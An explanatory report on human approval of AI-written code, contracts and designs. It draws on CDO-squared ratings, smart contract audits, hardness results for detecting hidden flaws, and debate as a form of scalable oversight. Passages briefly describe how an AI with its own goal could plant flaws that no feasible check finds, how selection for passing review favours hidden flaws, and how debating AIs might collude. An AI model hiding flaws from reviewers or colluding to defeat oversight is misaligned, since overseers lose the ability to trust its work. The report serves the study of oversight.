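# Human approval of AI-written code, contracts and designs that reviewers cannot fully understand

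## What it means to approve something the reviewer cannot fully understand

A sign-off is the formal approval, by a named person or body, that lets an artifact go forward. The artifact may be a financial security, a computer program, a contract or a bridge design. Signers have never known everything about what they approve, but they need to know enough that other people can infer something from the approval about how the artifact will behave. It is now doubtful that they do, because AI systems produce software, contracts and designs faster, and sometimes in more complicated forms, than signers can follow.

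Reviewers have faced much the same difficulty in two older kinds of approval. Credit rating agencies graded a security called the CDO-squared before the 2008 financial crisis, and security firms audit the programs that hold money on blockchains. Both practices have existed long enough for people to count the losses, so they are useful guides to the newer practice of approving AI-written code.

### A rating, an audit and a pull request

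A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) pools many debts and sells claims on the pool's payments in layers called tranches, ranked by priority. Junior tranches absorb losses first and senior tranches last, so a senior tranche can be much safer than the average debt underneath it, provided the debts do not all go bad at once. The tendency of debts to default together is called default correlation. A CDO-squared is a CDO whose pool consists of tranches of other CDOs, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explained in a complaint against Citigroup.

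That complaint concerned Class V Funding III, which Citigroup structured and marketed in early 2007. A companion complaint, SEC (2011), describes a $1 billion portfolio made up mainly of credit default swaps, contracts that in this deal passed on the losses of other CDOs exposed to the US housing market. The deal closed on 28 February 2007. On 7 November a rating agency downgraded every tranche, and twelve days later the deal was in default. According to the SEC, about 15 investors lost nearly all the money they had invested, while Citigroup collected roughly $34 million in fees. The SEC's *Citigroup Global Markets Inc.; Brian H. Stoker* reports that the bank also made at least $160 million by betting against part of the portfolio, and that it settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

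*Statement of Richard Michalek* (Michalek, 2010), the testimony of a lawyer who rated structured securities at Moody's from 1999 to 2007, describes how the firm generally reviewed deals of this kind, though not Class V specifically. The issuer bought the rating, usually through an investment bank. A quantitative analyst checked the bank's model of the deal, and a lawyer checked that the legal documents matched the model. Neither examined the underlying mortgages or loans. The group used those assets' existing ratings as inputs instead. Both the model's output and the existing ratings were proxy checks, meaning things a reviewer examines in place of the artifact's real behaviour. If a flaw in the documents surfaced after closing, Michalek wrote, the investors or the asset manager typically bore the cost, not the bank that had built the deal.

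A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves assets automatically, and it is often hard or impossible to change once it is live. Before launch, many developers commission a smart contract audit, a paid, time-limited review of the code by an outside security firm. In May 2021, the firm Hacken audited Merlin, a project offering financial services on a blockchain. Hacken's ten-page report lists 26 items checked and four issues found, and includes a disclaimer of any guarantee. As is typical, the project wrote the code and paid the auditor, who read the code, ran scanning tools on it and suggested fixes. Users who deposit money bear much of the loss if the auditor missed something, and few of them could read the code themselves.

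Software companies approve most of their code through pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase that a colleague usually reviews before they merge. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, Claude now writes most of these changes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it. An engineer directs and approves such work, and the employer pays for it. The engineer can look at the changed lines, the test results and the comments of an automated reviewer, which is also Claude. When a bad change gets through, the company and its customers suffer the consequences.

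Rating agencies, auditors and engineers who approve AI-written code all have weak independence, but for different reasons. Rating agencies and auditors take fees from the party that wants the approval. Engineers have no such client, but they have often commissioned the code themselves and want it finished, whereas a rating agency is at least a separate firm from the bank that pays it.

### What a signature can certify

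People read at least three different claims into a signature, and a good deal of trouble comes from mixing them up.

Approval can mean that the signer understands the artifact well enough to say what it will do and why, which is what outsiders tend to assume. Nobody understands anything completely, so this meaning needs a standard for how much understanding is enough. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a workable one for AI laboratories. The people responsible for a piece of work should be able to explain its design and behaviour to an independent auditor without AI help. No single person has to know all of it, as long as somebody on the team can explain each key part. They also don't have to explain the root causes of an AI model's behaviour, which nobody in the industry can yet do reliably.

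A signature can also certify that somebody carried out an agreed set of steps. Hacken's 26 checks are a claim of this sort, as is the statement that a Moody's rating committee met and approved. The value of such a claim depends on whether the steps would catch the flaws that matter. One very strong procedure is formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that an artifact meets its specification (the statement of what it must and must not do). An engineer can rely on the proof without following the code line by line, but somebody still has to understand the specification and judge whether its requirements are the right ones.

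The remaining claim is that the signer will be liable for whatever happens. Insurers routinely make this kind of promise about things they have barely inspected. Liability has value to the person relying on the signature even if the signer understood nothing, but only up to what the signer can pay and if the terms are enforceable. A disclaimer like the one in Hacken's report removes most of that liability.

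Bodkin and colleagues take a harder line, writing that "Approval of AI-written output without comprehension is meaningless." This is a fair warning to laboratories, and close to true by definition if it is only about comprehension. But it goes too far as a general claim, because a sound procedure or an enforceable promise to pay can protect people whether or not the signer understood the artifact. Part of the counter-argument is in their own paper, which cites experiments from 1996 in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Liability can therefore push a signer to understand the artifact, but only if the signer is able to understand it. Otherwise, liability settles who pays for a loss and does little to prevent it.

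Some professions try to certify the person as well as the work. Bodkin and colleagues cite rules for nuclear plant operators, drug manufacturers and the people who answer for company accounts. They add that these rules cover systems built on well-understood principles, and that current AI models are not built that way. Ordinary AI-written software falls somewhere between the two. Its programming language has exact rules, so an engineer can in principle work out what any line does, but it is hard to do this for every line and to work out what the lines do together.

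### Volume, complexity and interaction

A reviewer can miss a risk because there is too much material to review, because a single piece of work is too complex to follow, or because the dangerous behaviour appears only when the work is used alongside other systems or when conditions change. These problems often occur together, but they need different remedies.

When the problem is volume, the reviewer can understand each piece but doesn't have time to read them all. Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, gave a well-known example in a 2009 speech quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review. He estimated that a diligent investor would have to read about 200 pages for an ordinary mortgage-backed security and more than a billion for a CDO-squared. The second number looks too high, since at 200 pages each it would mean five million mortgage securities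 behind one investment, but his point holds with a much smaller number. If, for illustration, a CDO-squared held 100 CDOs, each holding 150 mortgage securities with no overlap between them, the investor would have 15,000 sets of documents to read, or 3 million pages. At two minutes a page, that would take one reader 100,000 hours, or about 50 working years.

Anthropic's 800 fixes pose the same problem on a smaller scale. One reviewer spending an hour on each fix would need 20 working weeks. Adding reviewers or checking a random sample helps with the volume. A team that does neither and merges the code anyway builds up comprehension debt, meaning that it has put off understanding code it has already accepted. Anthropic quotes an employee who described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

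Complexity is different because extra time may not help much. A reader can go through every line of an artifact and still be unable to say what the whole will do. In the deals that Michalek reviewed, ten bullet points in a banker's summary could turn into 10 to 15 pages of legal text about who was paid when, and a misplaced decimal could significantly change the obligation. The group could not fully assess the risk of certain deals without a simulation that followed losses along different possible paths. A mathematician at Moody's built one, and his colleagues kept using it long after he had left, so the firm was relying on one complicated artifact to approve others. Research on scalable oversight looks for methods that would let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not judge unaided.

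In the case of interaction, a reviewer may understand the artifact perfectly and still miss the danger, because the relevant facts lie outside it. Default correlation is an example. No amount of reading about one mortgage will reveal how many others will fail in the same month. Haldane (2009), in *Rethinking the financial network*, argued that connected systems have a tipping point. Within a certain range the connections spread a shock out and soften it, and beyond that range they pass losses along and amplify them. A long calm period is therefore weak evidence of safety, since the system may simply not have left the comfortable range. (Haldane was drawing on network models and on analogies with ecology and disease, so this explains how such a collapse can happen without measuring how likely one is.)

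Anthropic describes a routine software upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of model-training jobs. The trigger was one obscure debugging setting, which a reviewer reading only the upgrade would have had little reason to consider. A smart contract that takes a token's price from an outside market has a similar weakness, because it can do exactly what its auditor expected until the market moves sharply. The remedies for such failures are testing under realistic and hostile conditions, limits on how much damage one failure can do, and monitoring after release, since reading the code more closely adds little.

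Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI work to overwhelm human reviewers long before the work passes beyond what experts can understand. That is plausible for code. It may be less true of finance, where analysts dealt with volume by accepting existing ratings as inputs, and official inquiries later examined what those ratings had concealed. A shortcut that makes the reading manageable can also hide interactions between components. An approver who sees only summaries of a hundred components has little chance of noticing that they all depend on the same thing.

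### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before the company released its coding tool Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that lines of code measure quantity, not quality, and that the eightfold figure "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain."

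Reviewers have to read every line of code, whether or not it represents useful work. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of Anthropic's research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI had raised their output about fourfold, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. The poll and the line count cover different groups and periods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the amount of code to review has grown faster than the amount of finished work. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck.

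Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues, who also find that human review comments per line are falling in leading open-source AI projects. The growth extends beyond the laboratories. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, recorded about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in all of 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, according to Anthropic.

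The individual pieces of work are getting longer too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with the 50% time horizon, which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines as the time a human would need for software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of about an hour and a half in March 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks a year later. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's figures in November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update showed that recent models finished tasks that would take a person several working days, and that task length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

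The trend is more certain than the exact number of hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour estimate could mean anything from about 5 to 28 hours. Fithian also finds that the step from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

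Even at the low end, these numbers make sign-off harder. A 50% horizon means the model fails about half the time on tasks of that length. METR can tell the failures from the successes because it chose tasks with checkable answers. In an ordinary company, the reviewer often has to work out which is which. The surest way is to redo the work independently, which would take a skilled person several working days for the longest of these tasks.

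## Theory: how stacking magnifies errors and why some flaws are infeasible to find

A reviewer who cannot feasibly redo a piece of work has to rely on proxy checks. Economists and computer scientists who studied collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) found two ways these checks can fail even when everybody applies them correctly. First, when artifacts are built on other artifacts, a small error in one input can grow into a huge one. Second, a producer who knows about a flaw can sometimes leave it in work that is fully open to inspection, in a form that no feasible amount of checking would reveal.

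### A two-layer example

Suppose ten people each take out a loan, and each has a 5% chance of defaulting, independently of the others. An investor holds a tranche of this pool that fails if three or more loans default. If p is the default rate, the chance of exactly k defaults is C(10,k) × pᵏ × (1−p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(10,k) is the number of ways to pick k loans out of ten. At 5%, the chance of no defaults is 59.9%, of one 31.5%, and of two 7.5%. That leaves about a 1.15% chance of three or more, so the tranche is less than a quarter as likely to fail as any single loan in it.

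A bank then pools ten of these inner tranches, each backed by its own ten loans, and sells an outer tranche that fails if three or more of them fail. This is a miniature CDO-squared. Putting the inner tranches' 1.15% failure rate into the same formula gives the outer tranche a failure rate of about 0.017%, or one in 5,800, so a product built from a hundred mediocre loans looks almost riskless.

| Default rate of the loans | Inner tranche fails | Outer tranche fails |
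|---|---|---|
| 5%, independent | 1.15% | 0.017% |
| 6%, independent | 1.9% | 0.073% |
| 10%, independent | 7.0% | 2.9% |
| 5% on average, with a shared recession | 4.4% | 8.5% |

If the true default rate is 10%, the outer tranche fails about one time in 35, so doubling the default rate has multiplied the risk by more than 160. The inner tranche fails only when three loans default, so its failure rate grows roughly as the cube of the default rate p when p is small. The outer tranche's failure rate grows roughly as the cube of the inner tranche's, and therefore as about the ninth power of p. A pure ninth power would rise 512-fold when p doubles. The real increase is smaller only because the approximation gets worse as failures become common.

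Much smaller mistakes matter too. If the analyst believes the default rate is 5% and it is actually 6%, the outer tranche is more than four times as risky as stated. That mistake is easy to make, because with records of 1,000 independent past loans, the usual margin of error around a 5% default rate is about 1.4 percentage points either way.

The calculation so far assumes that the loans default independently. Suppose instead that one period in ten is a recession, in which 23% of loans default, and that 3% default the rest of the time. The average is still 5%, so an analyst who looked only at the average would notice nothing. But each layer is safe only if many loans rarely default together, and a recession makes that common because all hundred loans face the same economy. The outer tranche fails two or three times in a million in good times and 85% of the time in a recession. Overall it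 fails 8.5% of the time, about 500 times as often as with independent loans. This makes it riskier than the inner tranches, and riskier than lending to one of the borrowers directly.

### Simulations of real structures

Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, ran the same experiment on something closer to a real security. They simulated 40 CDOs, each backed by 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting over five years and paid back half its face value if it did. They set the default correlation at 0.20 within each CDO and zero between CDOs, and generated the defaults with a simplified version of the industry's standard model. In each CDO, a junior tranche absorbed the first 6% of losses, a mezzanine (middle) tranche the next 6%, and a senior tranche anything above 12%. They then pooled the 40 mezzanine tranches into a CDO-squared and divided it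 into tranches at the same points.

The bonds would have earned a rating just below investment grade. The mezzanine tranche of the ordinary CDO failed 2.07% of the time and earned the lowest investment-grade rating. The mezzanine tranche of the CDO-squared, made entirely of such tranches, almost never failed and earned AAA.

The tranche lost its AAA rating when the inputs changed. When Coval and colleagues raised the bonds' default probability from 5% to 7.5%, the bonds slipped a little within the BB range, but the tranche dropped to the BBB range. At 10%, it lost half its expected payoff and fell below the bottom of the rating scale, while the ordinary mezzanine tranche lost only 8% of its expected payoff. Raising the correlation within each pool from 0.20 to 0.40 also took the tranche from AAA to the B range, well below investment grade, and raising it to 0.60 cut the expected payoff by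 a quarter.

Doubling the default probability reduced the ordinary senior tranche's expected payoff by about 0.01%, so one layer of pooling under a thick cushion can be sturdy. The senior tranche of the CDO-squared was still rated AAA at a default probability of 10% but fell to the B range at 12.5%. An analyst who had stress-tested it at double the expected default rate would have seen no warning.

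Coval and colleagues chose numbers that broadly resemble the market but don't match any particular part of it. They also set the correlation between pools to zero throughout, so the simulation has no recession that hits every pool at once, and in that respect it probably understates the danger. In the real market, the pools did overlap. Many CDOs of the period held subprime mortgage bonds, which were already tranches of mortgage pools, often from the same regions and lending years. Coval and colleagues regard these CDOs as effectively CDO-squareds.

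Wojtowicz (2012), in *CDOs and the Financial Crisis*, put the shared cause back in. He gave each borrower a financial health score

V = √(αρ)·Y + √((1−α)ρ)·Z + √(1−ρ)·X,

where Y is the state of the economy, Z is luck that affects only one pool, and X is the borrower's own luck. A low score means an early default. The number ρ sets how closely borrowers in the same pool move together, and α sets how much of that comes from the economy at large. He chose a correlation of 12.5% within a pool and 3.5% across pools.

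He then compared a bond, a CDO tranche and a CDO-squared tranche that all had the same rating, a 10% chance of default over ten years and an expected loss of 5%. The fair annual premium for bearing the risk was 1.12 percentage points on the bond, 3.21 on the CDO tranche and 7.50 on the CDO-squared tranche. The premium is highest on the CDO-squared because its losses come almost entirely in recessions, when investors' other holdings are falling too. These figures assume that markets price these bonds as if defaults were twice as likely as they have been historically. He cites estimates of two to five times, and a higher multiple would widen the gap.

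The ratings in this exercise are correct by construction, so it shows a problem with sign-off in general. An approver can get the probability of failure exactly right and still not tell the buyer what else will be failing at the same time, which is what the buyer most needs to know. Diversification doesn't necessarily help. When Wojtowicz lowered the correlation within pools to 5%, the fair premium on the CDO-squared tranche rose to 12.7 points, because a better-diversified pool qualifies for the same rating with a smaller buffer against losses.

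Layered software checks let more flaws through when they share a blind spot. Take a hypothetical team that runs three checks on every change, each of which misses 10% of flaws. If the misses are independent, one flaw in a thousand gets past all three. But if 5% of flaws are of a kind that none of the checks can catch, about 5% get through, fifty times as many, even though each check still misses 10%. The checks may share such a blind spot when one AI model writes the code, drafts the tests and comments on the result. Measuring each check separately would not reveal it, so the team would have to plant known flaws and count how many pass every check.

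### A flaw in full view

The errors described so far are honest mistakes, which a buyer with the right inputs would avoid. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) examines what happens when the buyer has the right inputs but the seller knows something more. Three computer scientists and an economist, all then at Princeton, wrote the paper.

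The argument starts with an old puzzle about used cars. If a good car is worth $1,000 and one car in five is a worthless lemon, a buyer who can't tell them apart will offer at most $800. Owners of good cars may then refuse to sell, which leaves mostly lemons. The economist Peter DeMarzo showed in 2005 that a CDO can largely solve this problem for debts. The seller pools the assets, sells the senior tranche and keeps the junior one. The buyer then has little reason to worry about a few bad assets, and keeping the riskier piece signals the seller's good faith.

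In the model of Arora and colleagues, a bank sells many CDOs, whereas DeMarzo's seller offers only one. The bank owns many classes of assets, and one class might be mortgages from a single state to borrowers with similar credit scores. Assets in good classes pay out half the time, and assets in bad classes never pay. Buyers know these odds, how many bad classes to expect, and exactly which assets are in each CDO's pool, but only the bank knows which classes are bad. In the simplest version, each CDO pays a fixed sum unless the number of defaults in its pool passes a threshold.

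If the bank fills the pools at random, the bad assets are spread thinly and do little harm, much as DeMarzo's result suggests. But a self-interested bank can concentrate them in some of the products. Arora and colleagues measure the damage by the "lemon cost", the expected payout with no bad classes minus the expected payout when the bad classes are placed where they hurt the buyer most.

A buyer with unlimited computing power could protect himself by checking every possible group of asset classes and refusing to buy if any group appeared suspiciously often in some set of products. Random pooling almost never creates such a cluster, so any he found would almost certainly be deliberate. But with 1,000 classes, of which 100 might be bad, there are about 10¹⁴⁰ groups to check. Arora and colleagues show that, if a widely held conjecture is true, no other method will work in a reasonable time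 either.

The result is most extreme for the CDO-squared. In the all-or-nothing version, an honestly built security is worth almost its full payout and a dishonestly built one is worth almost nothing, but no feasible test can tell them apart. The gap is much smaller for the ordinary tranched kind, because each default subtracts only its own amount and cannot wipe out the whole payout. Traders mostly dealt in the ordinary kind, so the result matters less in practice. The paper argues in response that real losses often come in jumps too, since even a modest loss can lead to a downgrade, a price collapse and a lawsuit.

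### Dense subgraphs, and why honest sellers cannot prove their honesty

The difficulty comes from a problem about networks. Each product and each asset class is a dot, and a line joins a product to every asset class it contains an asset from. Random pooling places these lines at random. If the bank has concentrated the bad classes in certain products, there are more lines between those classes and products than chance would produce. Computer scientists call such a patch a dense subgraph. Many of them believe that when the patch is not too obvious, detecting it in a large random network is intractable, meaning that no algorithm can do it in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size).

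The best-studied relative of this problem is the planted clique, where the task is to tell whether a random network of n points contains a group of k points that someone has secretly joined to one another. *Low-degree lower bounds via almost orthonormal bases* (2025) explains that exhaustive search can detect the group once k exceeds about 2 log₂ n, but all known fast tests fail when k is far below √n. In a network of a million points, those thresholds are roughly 40 and 1,000, so exhaustive search could detect a group of 100, but no known fast test could.

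That describes what people know, and the hardness itself is still a conjecture. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) reports that decades of effort have produced no fast algorithm for the hard range, and cites negative results for several broad families of methods. *Detecting Arbitrary Planted Subgraphs in Random Graphs* (2025) extends some of this evidence to other shapes, and finds signs of a gap between possible and feasible detection only when the hidden shape is dense enough. Much of the evidence concerns one family of methods, low-degree polynomials. Researchers often take the failure of these methods as a sign that every fast method will fail, but *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) refutes a general conjecture to that effect. The refutation removes one general reason for confidence that planted cliques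 and dense subgraphs are hard to find, though it doesn't show that they are easy.

*Complex Financial Products*, a commentary published alongside a shorter version of the Arora paper, makes the related point that the assumption that dense subgraphs are hard to detect is less standard than the conjecture that P differs from NP, and could be false. The assumption is also stronger, because proving it would settle P versus NP as well. A fast detection algorithm would undo the result, and finding one wouldn't require solving P versus NP first. Researchers have begun to settle old conjectures in this area. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on 3 December 2026 two proofs of the VP versus VNP conjecture, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP.

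Even if the conjecture holds, anyone who finds a cluster can prove the tampering by pointing to it. But there seems to be no short proof that a network contains no cluster, so an honest bank has no direct way to show that it was honest. Buyers then have to treat every seller as a possible cheat and lower their offers, and honest sellers bear part of the cost. In some versions of the model, the buyer can't prove tampering even after the losses have come in. The shorter version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* adds that this would make the effect hard to confirm in historical data. The lack of proof also limits liability as a remedy, because a seller's promise to compensate buyers for tampering isn't worth much if nobody can establish that it took place.

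Critics raised two objections soon after the paper came out, in the comments on *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. They said that the authors had not calculated how long the search would take at the sizes found in real markets, and that a buyer might manage with an approximate price. Boaz Barak, a co-author, conceded that they had not studied real products thoroughly, but argued that the real world would probably be harder than their simple model. The first objection seems right, because a result about how difficulty grows gives little information about any particular portfolio. The second is weaker, because an approximate price good enough to separate honest products from rigged ones would itself be a test for rigging, and the conjecture rules out any fast test.

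This limit also probably wasn't what stopped anyone in 2007. The theorem describes what even the best possible buyer could not do, and actual buyers did far less than such a buyer could. Arora and colleagues note that rating agencies used fairly simple simulations that did not look for dense subgraphs, and Michalek's group at Moody's did not look at the underlying loans.

### Designs that resist tampering

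One way to make flaws harder to hide is to restrict the artifact. Arora and colleagues propose changing the formula that turns defaults into payouts. A product that depends on a simple count of defaults is sensitive to a modest number of bad assets. With other formulas, a seller would have to concentrate so many bad assets to affect the payouts that known algorithms could find the cluster. One candidate takes a majority vote within groups of three assets, then within groups of three of those results, and so on. They showed this only in a simplified setting, and it is not clear that investors would want such a product.

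*Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (Zuckerman, 2010) keeps the payout formula but removes the seller's freedom to design the pools. A regulator, or buyers acting together, would prescribe a fixed pattern of connections between asset slots and products, and a buyer could easily check that the seller had followed it. The seller would still choose which asset goes in which slot. But the pattern is an expander graph, meaning that any small group of assets is spread over nearly as many different products as its connections allow, so the seller has no dense cluster to exploit.

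Zuckerman's bound limits how far dishonest placement of assets can shift the value of a tranche. If each asset appears in d products, and every small group of assets reaches at least d − Δ different products per asset, the shift is at most 2Δ/d of what a crude worst-case estimate would allow. With d = 20 and Δ = 1, that is a tenth. The proof covers tranches of any seniority. It also allows assets to depend on shared factors such as the housing market, so it is more realistic in this respect than the model it responds to.

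This works because somebody designed the pattern and its proof together. Certifying an arbitrary pattern afterwards appears to be as hard as ever. The guarantee also covers only where the bad assets are placed, not how many there are, so the certificate would still be valid if every asset in the pools were worthless and the investors lost everything.

For people who approve AI-written work, Zuckerman's approach may be the most useful part of this literature. Reviewers can decide what form the work must take instead of leaving that to the producer. For example, a team can require small modules, a restricted set of operations or a standard contract template, and reject anything that departs from the required form, however good it looks. This will also exclude some good designs.

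### How far the result carries over to AI-written work

The bank in the model knows which assets are bad and profits from hiding them. An AI that misreads a requirement while writing code normally has neither that knowledge nor that incentive, so it doesn't choose the place where the error will be hardest to see. Accidental flaws also often cause a crash, a failed test or an odd result. The hardness result therefore has little bearing on ordinary bugs. It applies more directly to flaws placed deliberately by a malicious developer, or by an AI system that had acquired a goal of its own.

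In an intermediate case, selection can favor flaws that reviewers miss even if no one intends to deceive them. Suppose a company generates many versions of a program and discards every one that fails its checks. Any flaws that survive are ones the checks don't catch. The same thing happens more gradually if a developer trains a model to produce work that passes review. Wojtowicz describes a financial counterpart, in which an issuer who wants a certain rating has reason to fill the pool with bonds that pay unusually high yields for their grade. The agency's formula ignores yield, though a high yield is often a sign of extra risk.

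Some kinds of checking are hard even with no adversary present. Zuckerman lists several later results from finance. Brett Hemenway and Sanjeev Khanna proved that it is intractable to estimate how many failures a small shock will cause in a financial system, and Mark Braverman and Kanika Pasricha proved that pricing options on other options can be intractable too. An even stronger theorem, which depends on no conjecture, is that no algorithm can determine, for every possible computer program, whether it will ever do some particular thing.

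These are worst-case results, though. They prove that some instances are extremely hard to check, but the particular program a reviewer faces may well be easy. The reviewer can also send back anything too tangled to follow. Engineers can run a program under thousands of artificial conditions before release, whereas CDO buyers could not run the 2008 housing market in advance. This advantage is smaller for a smart contract, whose behaviour depends on live markets and on strangers with money at stake, and it nearly disappears for a legal contract.

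### When checking is easier than producing

Checking work is often easier than doing it, and people often defend human sign-off on those grounds. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) gives schedules, routes and proofs as examples of things that can be hard to find but quick to check. The P versus NP problem is the question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most researchers think the answer is no, but as of late November 2026 nobody had proved it.

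Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 39,888,977 takes some searching, but checking the answer 7,019 × 5,683 takes one multiplication. Research proofs can also be easier to check than to find. In 2026 an OpenAI model proved that Landau–Siegel zeros, a hypothetical kind of exception that had troubled number theorists for decades, do not exist. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, the original proof was eight pages long. One mathematician wrote a 19-page explanation of it, and others then cut the argument to six pages and later to five, which an expert could check in a few hours.

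Checking is this easy only when there is an exact standard of correctness and the producer supplies evidence that the checker can work through in reasonable time. The kind of claim matters just as much. "This route is under 500 kilometres" is easy to confirm by adding up distances, but "no shorter route exists" may require a search through all the others. Sign-off usually involves both kinds. An engineer can quickly confirm that a change fixes the reported bug, but the claim that it breaks nothing else covers everything the program might do, and one successful run can't establish that. Similarly, a lawyer can find the clause that lets a client terminate a contract much faster than she can rule out every combination of clauses that might expose the client to a legal claim.

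In Arora's example, a bank can easily put together a rigged portfolio that the buyer can't feasibly check. So checking is easier than producing only when the artifact comes with the right evidence, such as a machine-checked proof. Maier describes a public project in which 117 AI agents worked on P versus NP and had to get every claim past a proof checker. After about twenty hours they had 457 verified lemmas, but he found no sign that the main problem was closer to a solution.

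### What debate between AI systems would require

Most AI-written work comes with no such proof. One proposal for scalable oversight is to have a second AI system look for the flaw. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 under the name debate. Two AI systems defend opposite answers, a person judges, and only the winner earns a reward.

Suppose one system claims that a calculation of a million steps gives a certain result, and the judge can check a single step but not all of them. An opposing system disputes the result, and the two compare their values at the halfway point. If they disagree there, the error is in the first half, and if they agree, it is in the second. About twenty such halvings isolate one disputed step, which the judge can check. Irving and his co-authors showed that, with perfect play, debate could let a judge with limited computing power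 settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time. A judge who reads a written proof can settle only questions in NP, which most researchers believe to be a much smaller class.

In principle, that would help Arora's honest bank. An opponent with enough computing power would point to the cluster if there were one, so if it didn't, that would be good evidence that the portfolio was clean. But the opponent would need computing power that real buyers lack. The theory also assumes that the two systems compete rather than collude, that the question can be broken into steps, and that the judge gets the last step right. Only experiments can show whether human judges are that reliable. In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras eased the computing requirement with a form of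 debate in which the honest side needs only a feasible amount of work, even against a dishonest side with far more power. Their guarantee covers tasks that people could in principle do step by step, given enough time and consistent judgement.

Beth Barnes and Christiano described a harder problem in 2020. A dishonest debater can present a long argument that contains a mistake somewhere, without either side knowing where. The honest debater may be certain that the conclusion is wrong and still be unable to name the faulty step, so the halving procedure can't be directed at it. Similarly, Arora's buyer may suspect that some products are rigged but be unable to say which. In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published a protocol that avoids this problem, provided that the answer is stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates for individual steps do not change it much. The miniature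 CDO-squared is unlikely to meet this condition, since raising one estimate from 5% to 6% more than quadruples its failure rate.

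## Official inquiries: how rating agencies approved CDO-squared and similar securities

The record of how reviewers handled these securities is unusually full because US officials investigated the rating agencies three times between 2008 and 2011. In July 2008, the SEC reported shortcomings at every firm it had inspected. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission questioned former analysts in 2010. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations gathered the most material. Its investigators conducted more than 150 interviews and depositions and collected tens of millions of pages, according to its report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011).

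### From the bank's first call to the rating letter

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The CDO Machine* follows the construction of one CDO, Kleros Real Estate Funding III, which the Swiss bank UBS underwrote and the firm Strategos managed. Kleros III bought part of an A-rated tranche of a Citigroup mortgage security, together with junior tranches of other mortgage securities, and paid for them by issuing its own bonds. At least half of its tranches rated below AAA went into other CDOs. A CDO built from tranches of other CDOs is called a CDO-squared. ProPublica's *Banks self dealing super charged financial crisis* describes a daisy chain in which each new CDO bought the hard-to-sell pieces of earlier ones, and banks then created more CDOs to buy the new one's risky pieces.

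Gary Witt, a former manager in Moody's CDO group, told the Commission how the agency rated deals of this type between March 2004 and September 2005 (Witt, 2010, *Statement of Gary Witt*). A banker would call the managing director responsible for that kind of CDO, describe a deal planned for a month or two later, and ask for a rating. The director chose a quantitative analyst and a lawyer, mainly for their availability and expertise. The bank supplied its information through conference calls, visits and emails. Moody's analysts also spoke to the firm managing the assets, unless somebody had done so recently. The director usually chaired the committee that settled the rating, and Moody's sent its rating letter just before the deal closed.

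The committee relied largely on a model's output. For each tranche, the analyst calculated the expected loss under different combinations of interest rates, default timing and early repayment, which came to about a hundred numbers. Moody's then compared these with fixed benchmarks. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's preliminary staff report, *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), the expected loss over five years could be no more than $16 per $1 million for a AAA bond and about $6,000 per $1 million for a bond three steps above junk. The committee could depart from the modelled rating if the lawyer had found a problem in the documents.

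Moody's published this method, so a banker could work out the likely rating before calling the agency. Witt defended publishing it because outsiders could catch deviations and suggest improvements, but conceded that issuers would structure their deals to fit it. The offering documents also typically made the sale conditional on each tranche getting a particular rating, so a committee that wanted to give a lower one would have been holding up a finished deal.

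### Ratings built on ratings

Moody's CDO group worked from the existing ratings of mortgage securities, not from the underlying loans, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the other major agencies took a similar approach. A different group at Moody's had rated the securities, and the CDO analysts used a standard table to convert each rating into a default probability. If fraud or careless lending had made a security's rating wrong, the error carried over into the CDO's rating.

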